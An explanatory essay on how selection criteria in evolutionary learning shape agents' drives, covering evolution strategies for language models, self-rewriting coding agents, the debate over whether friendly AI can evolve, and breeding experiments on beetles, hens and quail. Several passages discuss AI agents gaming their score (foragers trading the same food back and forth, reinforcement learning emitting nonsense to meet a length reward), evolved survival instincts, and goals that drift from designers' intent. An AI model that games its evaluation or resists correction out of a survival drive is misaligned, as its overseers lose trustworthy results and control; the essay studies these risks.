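# How selection criteria in evolutionary learning shape an agent's drives, and whether it can value other minds

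## Evolutionary learning and the questions it raises

Evolutionary learning is a family of methods, modeled on biological evolution, for producing computer programs by repeated copying, variation and selection. A programmer starts with a collection of candidate programs, runs each one, keeps those that do best and replaces the rest with slightly altered copies of the ones kept. After many rounds, the collection usually includes programs that do far better than any in the first batch. Engineers use the method to design circuits and algorithms, and biologists use it to run controlled experiments on evolution itself. Since 2025, several groups have also applied it to language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

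Some of the programs this process produces are agents, meaning they take in information about their surroundings and act on it. An evolved agent behaves as though it has goals, and those goals depend in some way on the rule that selected its ancestors. People have argued since at least 2004 about whether any such rule could produce an agent that cares about anyone else.

### One generation, step by step

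In a simple example, the population is four simulated foragers on a grid that holds red and grey objects. Most of the red objects are food. Each forager inherits one number between 0 and 1, which sets how strongly it turns toward red objects. The programmer runs each forager for a fixed time and counts the food it collects.

That count is the forager's fitness, which is how well a variant does by the selection criterion, whatever decides which variants leave copies. Here the criterion is that a forager's chance of becoming a parent equals its count divided by the total, which is 20.

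| Forager | Attraction to red | Food collected | Chance of becoming the parent, per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 2 | 10% |
| B | 0.4 | 4 | 20% |
| C | 0.6 | 6 | 30% |
| D | 0.9 | 8 | 40% |

The algorithm now draws four parents, say B, C, D and D again. It copies each parent's number and adds a small random change, giving 0.35, 0.65, 0.85 and 0.95. These four replace the old population. Forager A has no offspring, and the average attraction to red has risen from 0.50 to 0.70.

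Part of that rise was luck. Over many repetitions of the same draw the new average would come out at 0.63, and the rest is what biologists call genetic drift, the accidents of sampling from a small group. The figure of 0.63 comes from the Price equation, a basic identity of evolutionary theory. If copying errors average out to zero, it reads:

change in average trait = covariance of trait and fitness ÷ average fitness

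In the example the covariance is 0.65 and the average fitness is 5, so the expected change is 0.13. The trait enters the formula only through its covariance with the score. The algorithm does not check why D collected more food.

In breeder selection, people set the criterion and control which systems get copied, as with the foragers. In ecosystem selection, no one sets a criterion, and systems spread or vanish depending on their own success.

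### Criterion, reward and drive

The foragers above do not learn during their lives, but many simulated agents do. With agents that learn, it is easy to confuse the criterion that selected them, what they learn from, and what they end up pursuing.

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) describes a simulation that separates fitness from reward. Each agent inherits a slightly mutated copy of its parent's reward function, which determines the signal it learns from during its lifetime, such as points gained for eating and lost for moving. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes well-rewarded actions more frequent, until it dies of hunger or old age. Its fitness is the number of offspring it leaves, but it never receives this number as a signal and learns only from its rewards.

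A drive is an internal state or evaluation that pushes an agent toward some outcomes and away from others. Reward functions give rise to drives, but an agent can also learn drives it did not inherit. For example, an agent whose lineage was selected for producing offspring may inherit a reward for eating. If it often finds food beside a pond, it may develop a drive to go to the pond itself, and keep going there for a while after the food has run out.

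A designer has good reason not to close these gaps by making the reward identical to the criterion. Reproduction is rare and comes late, so a short-lived learner would get almost no guidance from it. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argued that learning can improve an animal's behaviour only if the animal has an inborn way of evaluating how its actions affect its reproduction. They gave pain as an example, because much of what damages an animal hurts, so the animal avoids it. They called this a motivation system and held that it has to evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, found a range of reward functions that served an agent better than the obvious one taken directly from its task. A gap between criterion and reward therefore often helps an agent succeed by the criterion.

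### How evolutionary search differs from gradient descent

Engineers train most neural networks, including language models, by gradient descent. They calculate whether raising or lowering each of the network's adjustable numbers (its weights) would reduce the error, then shift all the weights slightly in those directions. This works only where a smooth chain of arithmetic leads from the weights to the error.

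Evolution strategies, the branch of evolutionary search that comes closest to this, do without the calculation. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied one to language models with billions of weights. Each round starts from the current weights θ and makes N copies, adding random noise ε to each. Every copy answers the training questions and gets a score R, which the program rescales so that the average copy scores zero. The weights then move by

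θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Rₙεₙ

where α sets the size of the step. Copies that scored above average pull the weights toward their own random changes, and copies that scored below average push them the other way. Qiu and colleagues call R a reward function, as engineers commonly do, but it does the work of a selection criterion: it settles how much each variant contributes to the next generation.

Because the method needs only a score for each variant, it can work with criteria that have no usable gradient. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), for example, the score depends on how a model's answer to a question relates to its separate answer about what it knows, and ordinary training has no gradient that runs across the two. The work also splits easily among many machines, which have to exchange only one number per variant. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*,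 Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) used this parallelism to train a small language model from scratch with populations of up to 1,048,576 variants.

Evolution strategies usually need a large number of trials. *SMC-ES* (2026), a paper on control systems, lists this as their main weakness compared with reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues found the reverse on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. With a population of only 30, their method usually needed less than a fifth of the evaluations to match reinforcement learning. It also raised one mid-sized model from 10.0% to 60.5% correct, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 32.5%. However, their models had already been through ordinary gradient training, which gave the search a very good starting point.

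*Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) argues that evolutionary learning and gradient descent differ less than textbooks suggest. In a standard equation of quantitative genetics, a population's average trait climbs the fitness gradient at a speed set by how much the population varies. Grimmer proves that the most common form of gradient descent, with the right kind of random noise added, faithfully simulates an evolving asexual population. Sarkar and colleagues prove that in very large models, with small enough mutations, the evolutionary update converges on the ordinary gradient. Findings about how selection criteria shape drives should therefore carry over, at least in part, to systems trained by gradient descent.

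The selection criterion only partly determines what a model learns, because the training method can matter even when the criterion is the same. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for matching the length of the shortest correct answer. Reinforcement learning sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols, unless the experimenters added a strong enough penalty for drifting away from the original model. The evolution strategy reached similar scores without the penalty and without producing nonsense. They suggest that the evolution strategy rewards a whole neighbourhood of variants, and that a trick that works for one exact setting of the weights tends to fail for its neighbours. This explanation is plausible but still lacks direct evidence, and the experiment covers only one model and one criterion.

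### Evolving code and evolving agents

In another line of work, the variants are pieces of source code and a language model writes the mutations. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Gemini models propose programs, automatic evaluators run and score them, and a database selects which programs go into the prompts for the next round. It produced a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. A year later, Google DeepMind was routinely using the system to help design its AI chips. The mutations are also becoming better informed. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model agent designs and runs experiments on a candidate program before submitting the next version. This system reaches the quality of earlier methods with far fewer evaluations.

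Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, evolved the agents themselves. Their system starts with one coding agent, a fixed language model with tools and instructions written in code. The agent reads its own performance logs, proposes an improvement and rewrites its code. The system tests the new version's programming skill and discards it if it does not run or can no longer edit code, since it could then have no descendants. Otherwise it joins an archive of possible parents, where agents with high scores and few offspring are most likely to be selected. After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%.

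These projects all use breeder selection, with criteria that concern mathematics, hardware and code. No one working on them was trying to produce an agent with a particular character.

### Can friendly AI evolve?

In his 2004 blog post *Can friendly AI evolve?*, the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson considered what would happen if someone evolved a general intelligence, and asked "is it possible to evolve an intelligence without an embedded survival instinct?" People tend to picture machine intelligence as a rival that will fight to stay switched on. Jurvetson wondered whether the wish to survive is part of intelligence itself or comes only from the evolutionary process that produced the intelligences we know. If it comes from the process, evolving a mind in a computer might produce it again.

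A commenter replied that self-preservation exists only because selection favoured it, and that a programmer could select for something else. If the simulated world had a "karma system" that rewarded selfless behaviour and punished selfish behaviour, the commenter argued, a selfless instinct should develop. The commenter had limited expectations for this, adding that "all bets are off" once a creature becomes self-aware and intelligent.

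Jurvetson doubted that it would work even as a foundation, because a population bred only for karma would die off in any competitive environment outside the laboratory, just as a perfectly selfless human would consume nothing and soon die. If forager D collects eight units of food and needs three to keep running, giving away all eight scores higher than giving away five when the score counts units given away. In the laboratory, the algorithm copies the forager that gives away all eight, because copying requires nothing from the forager. Where foragers have to feed themselves, that forager stops running at once, while one that gives away five keeps running.

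This argument rules out pure selflessness, a fairly easy case, but leaves open what happens to the forager that keeps three and gives five. Jurvetson considered changing the criterion to "live for some time and be selfless", but replied that this would again select for survival, and perhaps for the survival instinct. Zhang and colleagues' rule of discarding agents that cannot edit code is a current example of such a requirement, though passing it doesn't show that an agent wants descendants, only that it can have them. The dispute continues. *The Selfish Machine* argues that even ruthless market competition among AI systems probably would not favour selfish ones, but that it would be gravely dangerous if they came to reproduce without human supervision.

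Jurvetson also asked how anyone would define and apply a karma score. The difficulty is more than practical, because a score that counts units given away gives the same credit whether five units go to a hungry animal or down a hole. Describing what this score leaves out requires three more terms. A sentient being is one that can have experiences that are good or bad for it. A model of other minds is an internal representation that an agent uses to predict what another being perceives, wants or feels. Concern means giving weight to another being's welfare for its own sake, and not only as a means.

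A delivery robot that steers around pedestrians because it loses points for collisions may have neither a model of other minds nor any concern for them. It only has to predict where bodies will move. A swindler has an excellent model of the victim's hopes but no concern for the victim. Both may behave impeccably as long as someone is scoring their behaviour, and the score would not distinguish them from an agent that cared.

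Looking inside the agent may not settle the question either. Jurvetson (2006) observed in a follow-up essay, *the dichotomy of design and evolution*, that people who evolve a system can know exactly how the process works and still not understand the result. The example was a program evolved by the computer scientist Danny Hillis, which sorted numbers well but had code that was a mystery to read. Programs from AlphaEvolve are easier to follow, and Google DeepMind counts their readability among their advantages, but the weights of an evolved neural network cannot be read in this way.

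The 2004 exchange leaves three questions open. The first is what drives a given selection criterion produces. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose answer Jurvetson posted under the original question, thought that evolving a friendly AI looked impossible because the evolved drives never faithfully preserve the selection criterion. The second is whether an agent with no model of other minds would spare sentient beings because it had no notion of them as rivals or victims, or would harm them the way a combine harvester harms the mice in a wheat field. The third arises if neither the criterion nor the agent's ignorance protects anyone. A designer who wants the agent to care about other beings would then have to specify which beings count, what is good for them, and what the agent would have to do to show that it gives their welfare any weight.

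## Why evolved agents do not want what they were selected for

In his reply to Jurvetson, Yudkowsky argued that natural selection has a single criterion, genetic fitness, yet humans have hundreds of drives, none of which exactly matches it. Humans do not even have the concept of genetic fitness until they study biology. He expected directed evolution to produce a similar mismatch between an agent's drives and the criterion it was selected for. Writers on AI risk have since made human evolution a standard example of how training can go wrong, and critics have attacked the example on several grounds.

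### The argument of 2004

An allele, meaning one version of a gene, takes over a population if it leaves more copies than its rivals, for whatever reason. Selection therefore keeps traits that went along with fitness in the time and place where it operated. The Price equation describes this relationship as covariance between a trait and fitness, and Yudkowsky wrote that human drives "statistically covaried with fitness in our ancestral environment".

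An evolved agent pursues proxies instead of fitness itself. A proxy is something that correlated with fitness during selection. People want sweet food and sex, for example, because sweetness correlated with nourishment and sex with offspring. Each proxy covers only part of what reproduction requires, so an agent has many of them.

A covariance belongs to a particular environment, and environments change. Suppose forager D found its eight units of food by visiting ten red objects. On a new grid where only one red object in ten is food, ten visits bring in one unit, although D's drive has not changed. Natural selection involves no forecasting, so nothing prepared human drives for contraception or gene editing. Yudkowsky called people's attitude toward natural selection a spandrel, the biologists' term for a by-product of traits that evolved for other reasons.

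None of the drives therefore refers to fitness, and once circumstances change, they stop serving it too. Before the change, someone who watched only the behaviour would have noticed nothing wrong. Yudkowsky considered the problem "intrinsic" to any process that optimizes by correlation, including directed evolution, where people choose the criterion. If so, a karma score would fare no better than natural selection, and Yudkowsky concluded that evolving a friendly AI "looks impossible". In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled making the same case to a would-be builder of general AI who had been very impressed with evolutionary algorithms, telling this person that finding the right fitness metric would not be enough.

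The argument is hard to fault up to the loss of the criterion. But its conclusion also requires that an agent hold the designer's criterion exactly, or at least that a near miss be about as bad as a complete one. The 2004 reply leaves out this premise, and parents are a difficult case for it. Selection for surviving offspring never produced a wish for gene copies, but it did produce love of children, and most parents feed their children without needing a reason. A designer who made an agent as friendly as parents are loving might be satisfied, but might not be if the agent were powerful enough to remake the circumstances in which its drives had worked. Much of the later dispute concerns this premise.

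### Fitness-maximizers and adaptation-executers

Evolutionary psychologists distinguish fitness-maximizers, which would have fitness as their goal and work out how to increase it, from adaptation-executers, which act on particular drives and reflexes that served their ancestors. Humans and all other known animals are adaptation-executers.

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky (2007) asked why evolved organisms don't simply want genetic fitness. An organism born with the concept of genetic fitness and a library of strategies could eat fatty food for as long as that helped it reproduce and stop when it learned otherwise. It would need no separate hunger, and it wouldn't invent condoms or cookies. Yudkowsky thought such a design looked quite possible in principle, but it is hard to evolve because each small step towards it must improve fitness. Wanting genetic fitness is useless to an animal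 that cannot work out how eating affects its chances of having grandchildren. Animals had to eat for hundreds of millions of years before any could reason that way, so drives like hunger had already evolved by then.

This explanation is persuasive for animals but applies less well to AI. A language model that already understands what a test score is can connect its actions to the score from the first round of selection, so selection could produce a model that truly maximizes the score.

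### The demand for deduction

Yudkowsky also named an alternative in his 2004 reply. He said that building a friendly AI would require a system that rewrites its own code by "deductive abstract reasoning", with a probability close to 100% that each new version keeps the current goal. The probability matters because the risk of losing the goal compounds with each rewrite. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of preserving the goal, the chance that it survives 100 rewrites is about 37%. At 99.9%, the chance falls to about 37% after 1,000 rewrites.

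Jurvetson answered that it was not obvious how friendliness would come out of self-modifying code, which seemed a powerful way to improve a design but risked getting out of control. That objection is correct but incomplete. Proving that a code rewrite preserves the target works just as well for a badly chosen target, so the method protects friendliness only after someone has supplied it. Someone also has to write the target in a form that proofs can use. In a language model, whatever works as a goal is spread over billions of weights and isn't written in any line of code.

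Yudkowsky's standard also rules out much more than evolution. Ordinary training fails it too, because gradient descent works from a sample of examples and so also optimizes by correlation. Zhang and colleagues' self-rewriting coding agents keep a new version because it passes tests, without proof that it has kept any of the old version's aims. Deduction would prevent drift between versions if it were available, but the standard is of little use for choosing between ways of building AI today, because the leading systems all fail it.

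### What the best reward function looks like

Yudkowsky described the gap between fitness and drives as a failure to preserve the goal of selection. Singh and colleagues formalized the gap mathematically, and in their version a good designer would often choose to have one.

They start with a learning agent A, a set R of reward functions it could have, and a distribution of environments it might be born into. Putting the agent in an environment E with a reward function r produces a history h, the record of everything that happens as the agent learns there. A fitness function F gives each history a score. The optimal reward function is

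r* = the r in R that maximizes the average of F(h) over environments E

The definition does not require r* to resemble F, and r* depends on the agent as well as on the world, because a slow or forgetful learner may need different rewards from a quick one.

The main example is a world of 36 squares, divided by walls into four connected rooms. One corner has food and another has water. These locations vary between environments but stay fixed for an agent's whole life of 75,000 steps. Eating removes hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to fitness. Drinking does not directly add to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 per step, so an agent that stays beside the food soon goes hungry.

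The reward could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 ways of assigning values between −1 and 1 to the four combinations. This was the best one:

| State of the agent | Fitness gained per step | Best reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
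| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The agents were nearly always hungry, and a hungry agent received 0.04 less reward on each step when it was also thirsty. The fitness measure did not include this penalty. Many reward functions outperformed the best one that tracked fitness alone, and all of them penalized thirst. Performance depended heavily on the size of the penalty and peaked at 0.04. Some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agents stayed hydrated but ate too little.

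In principle, an agent rewarded only for food could do without the thirst penalty, because its learning method finds the best behaviour if given unlimited experience. But its lifetime is limited, and it benefits from a drink only after it has crossed the grid and eaten. The thirst penalty gives it immediate feedback.

A second experiment produced something like curiosity. The world now had two boxes, and a closed box contained food that escaped unless the agent opened the box and ate on the next step. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing an agent did in the first half could directly affect its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions still made a half-open box less unpleasant to a hungry agent than a closed one. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, so they already knew how to get the food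 when it appeared, while agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn.

These results strengthen Yudkowsky's second step. Even a perfect search for agents that eat a lot would produce agents that also want water, and agents that open empty boxes. The results also show how the third step would follow. If the food in the first world ran out for good, the agent's best available reward would be −0.01 per step. It would get that by staying at the water and drinking, though drinking would no longer help its fitness.

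A designer can influence which proxies form by deciding what to vary during selection. Because food and water moved from one environment to the next, no reward function could build in a liking for a particular corner, and each agent learned the locations for itself. The reward did reflect the fact that drinking makes eating possible, because that stayed constant. If red objects were food on half of the foragers' grids and grey objects on the other half, attraction to red would bring no advantage on average, and selection would favour foragers that sampled both. This protects only against the changes the designer thought to include.

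Singh and colleagues tested every reward function in small sets, so their experiments identified the best drives in those sets but did not show that evolution would find them.

### Inherited goals in a population

Ackley and Littman (1991), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, had already used evolution for the search. Their simulated organisms received no score, and the environment supplied only birth and death. This makes learning difficult, because a learner's only undeniable sign of failure is its own death.

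Their solution was to let the organisms inherit goals along with behaviour. The genes specified two neural networks. An action network turned what the organism sensed into what it did, and its inherited weights served as instincts. An evaluation network used the same input to rate the organism's situation with a single number. When the rating rose after an action, learning made that action more likely in similar conditions, and when it fell, less likely. Learning changed the action network but not the evaluation network. Offspring inherited the genes but nothing their parents had learned.

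Populations that combined evolution with learning survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations with only one. Ackley and Littman then let one successful population run far past the original time limit. It survived for a long while but eventually died out.

This experiment is closer to Yudkowsky's picture than the exhaustive search is. The evaluation network is a drive in the full sense, because it determines what counts as an improvement for the organism, and the procedure never compares it with fitness. An organism that rates a dangerous situation highly will learn to seek it out. Selection removes the mistake only if those organisms leave fewer descendants, and it cannot remove a mistake about situations that none of them have encountered. Evolved goals were also useful in the experiment, since populations that had them outlasted those that relied on instinct alone.

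### Whether evolution had a target at all

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (Sotala, 2023) uses a worked example about breeding moths to argue that fitness was never the target of selection, so humans cannot have missed that target.

A breeder who likes pale moths has 100 of them: 36 with two copies of a "light" allele, 48 with one copy and 16 with none. All of the first group look pale enough to breed, as do 75% of the second and 50% of the third. If each chosen moth contributes 100 sex cells, the light allele goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark allele from 80 to 2,600. Dividing the new count by the old gives a fitness of 45 for the light allele and 32.5 for the dark. The breeder was optimizing for paleness, and these fitness figures measure how strongly. Sotala argues that it would be odd to say the breeder was optimizing for fitness.

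The same holds in nature, except that the trait under selection keeps changing. England's peppered moths were mostly pale until factory soot favoured dark ones, and became mostly pale again when the air cleared. On this view, people were selected for a mixture of things, including caring about children, and they still care about them. Sotala cites a 2022 survey in which 22% of respondents neither had nor wanted children, while the other 78% had them or wanted them. Contraception changed less than Yudkowsky supposed, because people could always limit their families through infanticide or neglect. An AI selected steadily for one thing should stay closer to what it was selected for than humans, who were selected for many things. Sotala offers this as weak evidence and advises caution about the analogy with evolution.

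Biological theory supports the premise. *Concepts of fitness and selection* examines four definitions of fitness and argues that, under each, fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection, so the basic theory can be stated without mentioning fitness.

Sotala's point fairly corrects the claim that evolution "wanted" gene copies. It weakens the 2004 argument less, because that argument needs only a regular relation between what leaves copies and what the agent pursues. It also doesn't settle what happens when people set the criterion. The moth example was meant to remove the gap between what the breeder wants and what the breeder selects, but the gap is still there. The breeder wanted pale moths and selected moths that looked pale, and 8 of the 80 parents carried no light allele. That error is small for colour, and later generations correct it, but a breeder selecting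 for drives sees only behaviour, and quite different drives can produce the same behaviour for as long as conditions stay the same.

### Whether humans are a success

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, accepts that evolution can have something like a score and argues that humans have done extremely well by it. In AI research, alignment means making a system pursue what its makers intend. Measured by the number of copies of a species' genes, with a typical great ape species set at 1, humans score more than 10,000. Cannell adds that if intelligence usually broke the link between minds and reproduction, archaeologists might expect to find the ruins of intelligent species that stopped reproducing, but none have been found.

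Cannell thinks the critics focus on one detail of the design, the lack of an explicit desire for fitness, when only the result matters. Evolution used several overlapping mechanisms, and some people do consciously want many descendants. If the other mechanisms failed, those people's genes would spread.

Commenters objected that selection favours genes that increase their share of the gene pool, whatever happens to the size of the population. For example, a gene might give its carriers 10% more offspring than other members of the species, but lower everyone's offspring by 20% once it is common. It would spread until every individual had it, and a population that used to replace itself exactly would then shrink by 12% per generation. Sotala's post gives a real-world example from a textbook, in which bushes that evolve trunks shade their neighbours and take over, but once all of them have trunks,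 each produces less fruit than before. The commenters said that humans are clearly not trying to increase their genes' share, since they know how to leave more copies of their genes and usually choose not to.

Cannell replied that selection also acts between groups and species, where it penalizes genes that ruin their carriers, and that humans are not a failure by any reasonable score. One commenter answered that by far most selection happens within a gene pool.

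Yudkowsky and Cannell are largely answering different questions. Yudkowsky's argument is about what evolved agents want, and a large human population does not show that anyone wanted one. Cannell is asking how things turned out, which is reasonable, since a designer might not care what an AI wants if the results are good. But the human record is a single case, from a period when people had limited power over their own biology. How reassuring it is depends on whether people's desires still lead to reproductive success as that power grows.

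### Whether AI training resembles evolution

Most of these critics oppose the position that Soares (2022) sets out in *A central AI alignment problem*. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", when AI systems become very capable in areas far beyond their training but their alignment does not extend to those areas. His central analogy is human history, in which people learned to reason about anything, including genetic fitness, and used that ability to get more of what they already enjoyed.

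Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that this happened for reasons peculiar to evolution. Human evolution ran on two levels. The outer level adjusted the genome slightly once a generation. On the inner level, each brain learned throughout life, but nearly all of what it learned was lost at death. If a brain updates twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years for each step of the outer level. Once culture let people pass on even a small part of what they had learned, progress became far faster. AI developers don't waste learning on this scale, so Pope does not expect a comparable jump.

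Pope also rejects the usual account of what went wrong with human drives, in which people were trained in the ancestral environment and then placed in the modern one. He argues that modern people learn their values in the modern environment, from birth. An ancient hunter and a modern office worker are the results of two separate training runs with the same starting design, so it is no surprise that they turn out differently. A trained AI system that meets new inputs is a different case, because it is the result of a single training run.

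*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* appeared after Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. Pope accepts that AI systems could speed up their own development by contributing to research or seeking out new training data, and that this resembles human culture. The response questions why the effect would then be so much smaller than that of human culture.

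Pope's essay is a weaker objection for evolved agents than it seems. Pope calls the near-total mismatch between human values and genetic fitness an easily predicted consequence of the two-level process. Ackley and Littman's organisms come from such a process, as would any agent that inherits an evolved reward function and learns from it. In Singh and colleagues' first world, the inner level took 75,000 steps for each trial of a reward function, far fewer than a billion, and the best drives already differed from fitness. Pope and Yudkowsky therefore agree about these agents but disagree about systems whose weights are trained directly. Qiu and colleagues' evolution strategy also trains weights directly, since it involves no separate lifetime of learning.

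Even for directly trained systems, the evidence is clearer about behaviour than about drives. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between invented characters, one speaker complains that people who rely on the evolutionary analogy ignore how often engineers successfully train networks for very specific tasks. Such training does work, but many different drives could produce the same performance, and the disagreement is about what those drives do in untested conditions.

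### The dispute since 2025

Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training and offers a different analogy. In it, a demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. Ev gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a carefully chosen set of innate drives, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sugar. Ev tests the design in the Africa of the time, finds that it works, and leaves. Ev corresponds to AI programmers, and a human lifetime corresponds to AI training.

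When Ev returns in 2025, every drive is still there, as Sotala would predict. People still like sweet things, and have invented ice cream. They take drugs to suppress the appetite Ev gave them and use hormones to switch off their fertility. Byrnes notes that if they wanted genetic fitness for its own sake, they would be bidding their life savings for the chance to donate sperm. The lack of that goal had made little difference in the test environment, but it mattered more as people gained the ability to remake their surroundings.

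Byrnes also uses the story to test Cannell's optimism. If people one day replaced their DNA with a sturdier artificial molecule, Ev might be pleased or horrified, depending on whether the aim was heredity in general or DNA in particular. The original design had not required Ev to decide, because a designer can leave a criterion vague as long as every available outcome satisfies both readings.

Yudkowsky's newer version of the argument, which Byrnes quotes, has a similar basis. An agent's false beliefs get corrected when predictions based on them fail, but nothing similar corrects a goal that matches the designer's in every tested case and differs elsewhere. Getting better at understanding the world would therefore not bring the agent's goals closer to the designer's.

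According to Byrnes, optimists such as Beren Millidge and Pope respond that it is generally easier to know what people want than to bring it about. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be against making one. An AI that had learned human preferences could apply them to things no human knows how to do, and ask when it was unsure. Its developers could also test it, look inside it and supervise it, whereas Ev was away for 100,000 years.

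Byrnes thinks much depends on how independently the AI operates. If people take part in nearly every step, they can clarify their wishes as new options appear. A system that generates ideas, evaluates them itself and builds on the results will keep reaching situations that nobody supervised. In January 2025, Byrnes thought the public models did not do this to any significant degree, and noted that mathematics was the easy case because proof checkers can evaluate the ideas. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. Moral questions still have no equivalent of a proof checker, and Byrnes is mostly pessimistic about the available approaches.

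This has changed the argument considerably since 2004. Few of the participants now claim that selection can never make agents want what they were selected for, and that friendliness is therefore impossible. They disagree about how reliable imperfect drives remain once an agent starts changing its own circumstances. Human history provides only one example of this, and it is still unfolding.

### A mismatch can also help

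It can be an advantage to a designer when an agent does not want what it was selected for, because the selection criterion is usually a crude proxy for what the designer wants. Both camps tend to see this only as something to fear.

If foragers are bred on a karma score that counts units of food given away, two that wanted a high score could pass the same unit back and forth all day. A forager that had instead picked up the proxy of feeding hungry neighbours would score lower but be much closer to what the designer intended. The designer needs agents with good drives, and wanting a high score is rarely one of them. Human social drives also now extend well beyond whatever selection first favoured in them. Byrnes lists raising puppies, alongside ice cream and video games, as something that appeals to innate drives more directly than what came before. Raising a puppy benefits the puppy but does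 little to spread the owner's genes.

Luck of this kind is hard to arrange, because the two sorts of forager score the same until they have a chance to cheat. Varying the environments during selection helps against crude proxies, as it did with attraction to red, but it may favour the wrong agents when they can reason about the score. An agent with a narrow but decent drive will fail in some environments, whereas one that wants the score can work out what each environment rewards. The more thoroughly the designer varies the tests, the greater the second agent's advantage. Animals could not become fitness-maximizers because they could not understand what selected them, but an agent that can reason about the score would not have that limitation.

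## What a selection criterion produces besides the trait it measures

Breeding beetles and hens for a score changes a good deal besides the trait the breeder measures, even though the animals cannot reason about the score. The clearest evidence comes from animals kept in groups, where part of each animal's score depends on its neighbours. There, a small change in what the breeder measures can make a population more violent or more peaceful.

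### Beetles selected by the population

Flour beetles eat one another's eggs and young. In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976), the biologist Michael Wade selected whole populations of them. Every 37 days he chose which populations would found the next set based only on their number of adults, taking those with the most in one group of lines and those with the fewest in another. After nine rounds, the high lines averaged 178 beetles and the low lines 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. A 2014 review, *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, adds that Wade formed the groups at random and that selecting individual beetles did not work.

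Wade selected beetle populations by their number of adults, a count that doesn't distinguish restraint in breeding from cannibalism. A population can end up with 20 adults because the females lay fewer eggs, because the larvae die, or because the adults eat them. People often retell the experiment as one in which selection for small populations was supposed to produce beetles that held back from breeding but produced cannibals instead. Cannibalism is a likely cause in this species, but the gap between 178 and 20 adults doesn't show how much of the difference it caused. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures* finds signs that, in the lines selected for large populations, what helped a population conflicted with what helped a beetle within it. A beetle that eats eggs gains a meal but lowers its population's count, so selection for large populations has to work against a habit that benefits individual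 beetles.

### Hens selected by the cage

Laying hens that share a cage peck each other, sometimes to death, and farmers have long trimmed their beaks to limit the damage. In 1982 the animal breeder William Muir began selecting White Leghorns for life in shared cages. He housed each sire's family together in one cage and kept or rejected the whole family based on the group's survival and egg production, without including pecking in the criterion (Muir, 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*).

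Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, with most of the improvement coming by the third. Unselected hens living alone had a mortality of 9.1%, so the selected hens died no more often when housed together than unselected hens did alone. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year, mainly because the hens lived longer. Average survival rose from 169 days to 348, which would have raised the total to about 181 eggs at the old laying rate of 0.52 a day. The rest of the increase came from faster laying.

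The 1996 paper compares one selected line with an unselected control, so it does not test the selection of individual hens. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* gives a neater version, in which Muir bred one line from the best hen in every cage and another from all the hens in the best cages, and the first line became "a nation of psychopaths". *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) does support the contrast between the two methods. It reports that individually selected quail laid less, pulled out one another's feathers and died more often, while group-selected quail had nearly perfect plumage.

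Seven generations of selection produced hens that could live together in a cage, but not a generally peaceable breed. Craig and Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages: behavioral responses*, compared the selected hens with unselected hens and a commercial strain. In cages of twelve, the selected hens fought least and the commercial hens most. In staged contests between two birds, however, the selected hens did no differently from the unselected ones, and the selected males were more aggressive than unselected males and tended to dominate them. The selection criterion was how laying hens fared in cages, so a male's own aggression did not reduce his family's chance of being selected.

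The 2013 quail experiment shows how a criterion can have this much effect on behaviour it does not measure. Muir and colleagues selected two lines for weight at 43 days, using the same statistical estimate of each bird's genetic merit and counting a bird that died as weighing nothing. The lines differed only in whether the 16 birds in each cage came from a single family or from different families. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed cages, and mortality was 6.6% and 8.5% respectively.

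A quail's genes affect its own weight and, through fighting and competition for food, the weight of its cage mates. Genes that made a bird heavier tended to make its cage mates lighter. Muir and colleagues estimated the genetic variance in the birds' effects on their own weight at 24.6, and the covariance between a bird's effect on itself and its effect on each cage mate at −1.2. As in the Price equation, the response to selection depends on a covariance, here between a bird's weight and the total effect of its genes on the flock's weight. Selecting the heaviest birds from cages of unrelated birds gains 24.6 and loses 1.2 for each of 15 cage mates, or 18 in total, which leaves 6.6. If the birds had been somewhat more competitive, the sum would have been negative, and breeding from the heaviest would have made the flock lighter.

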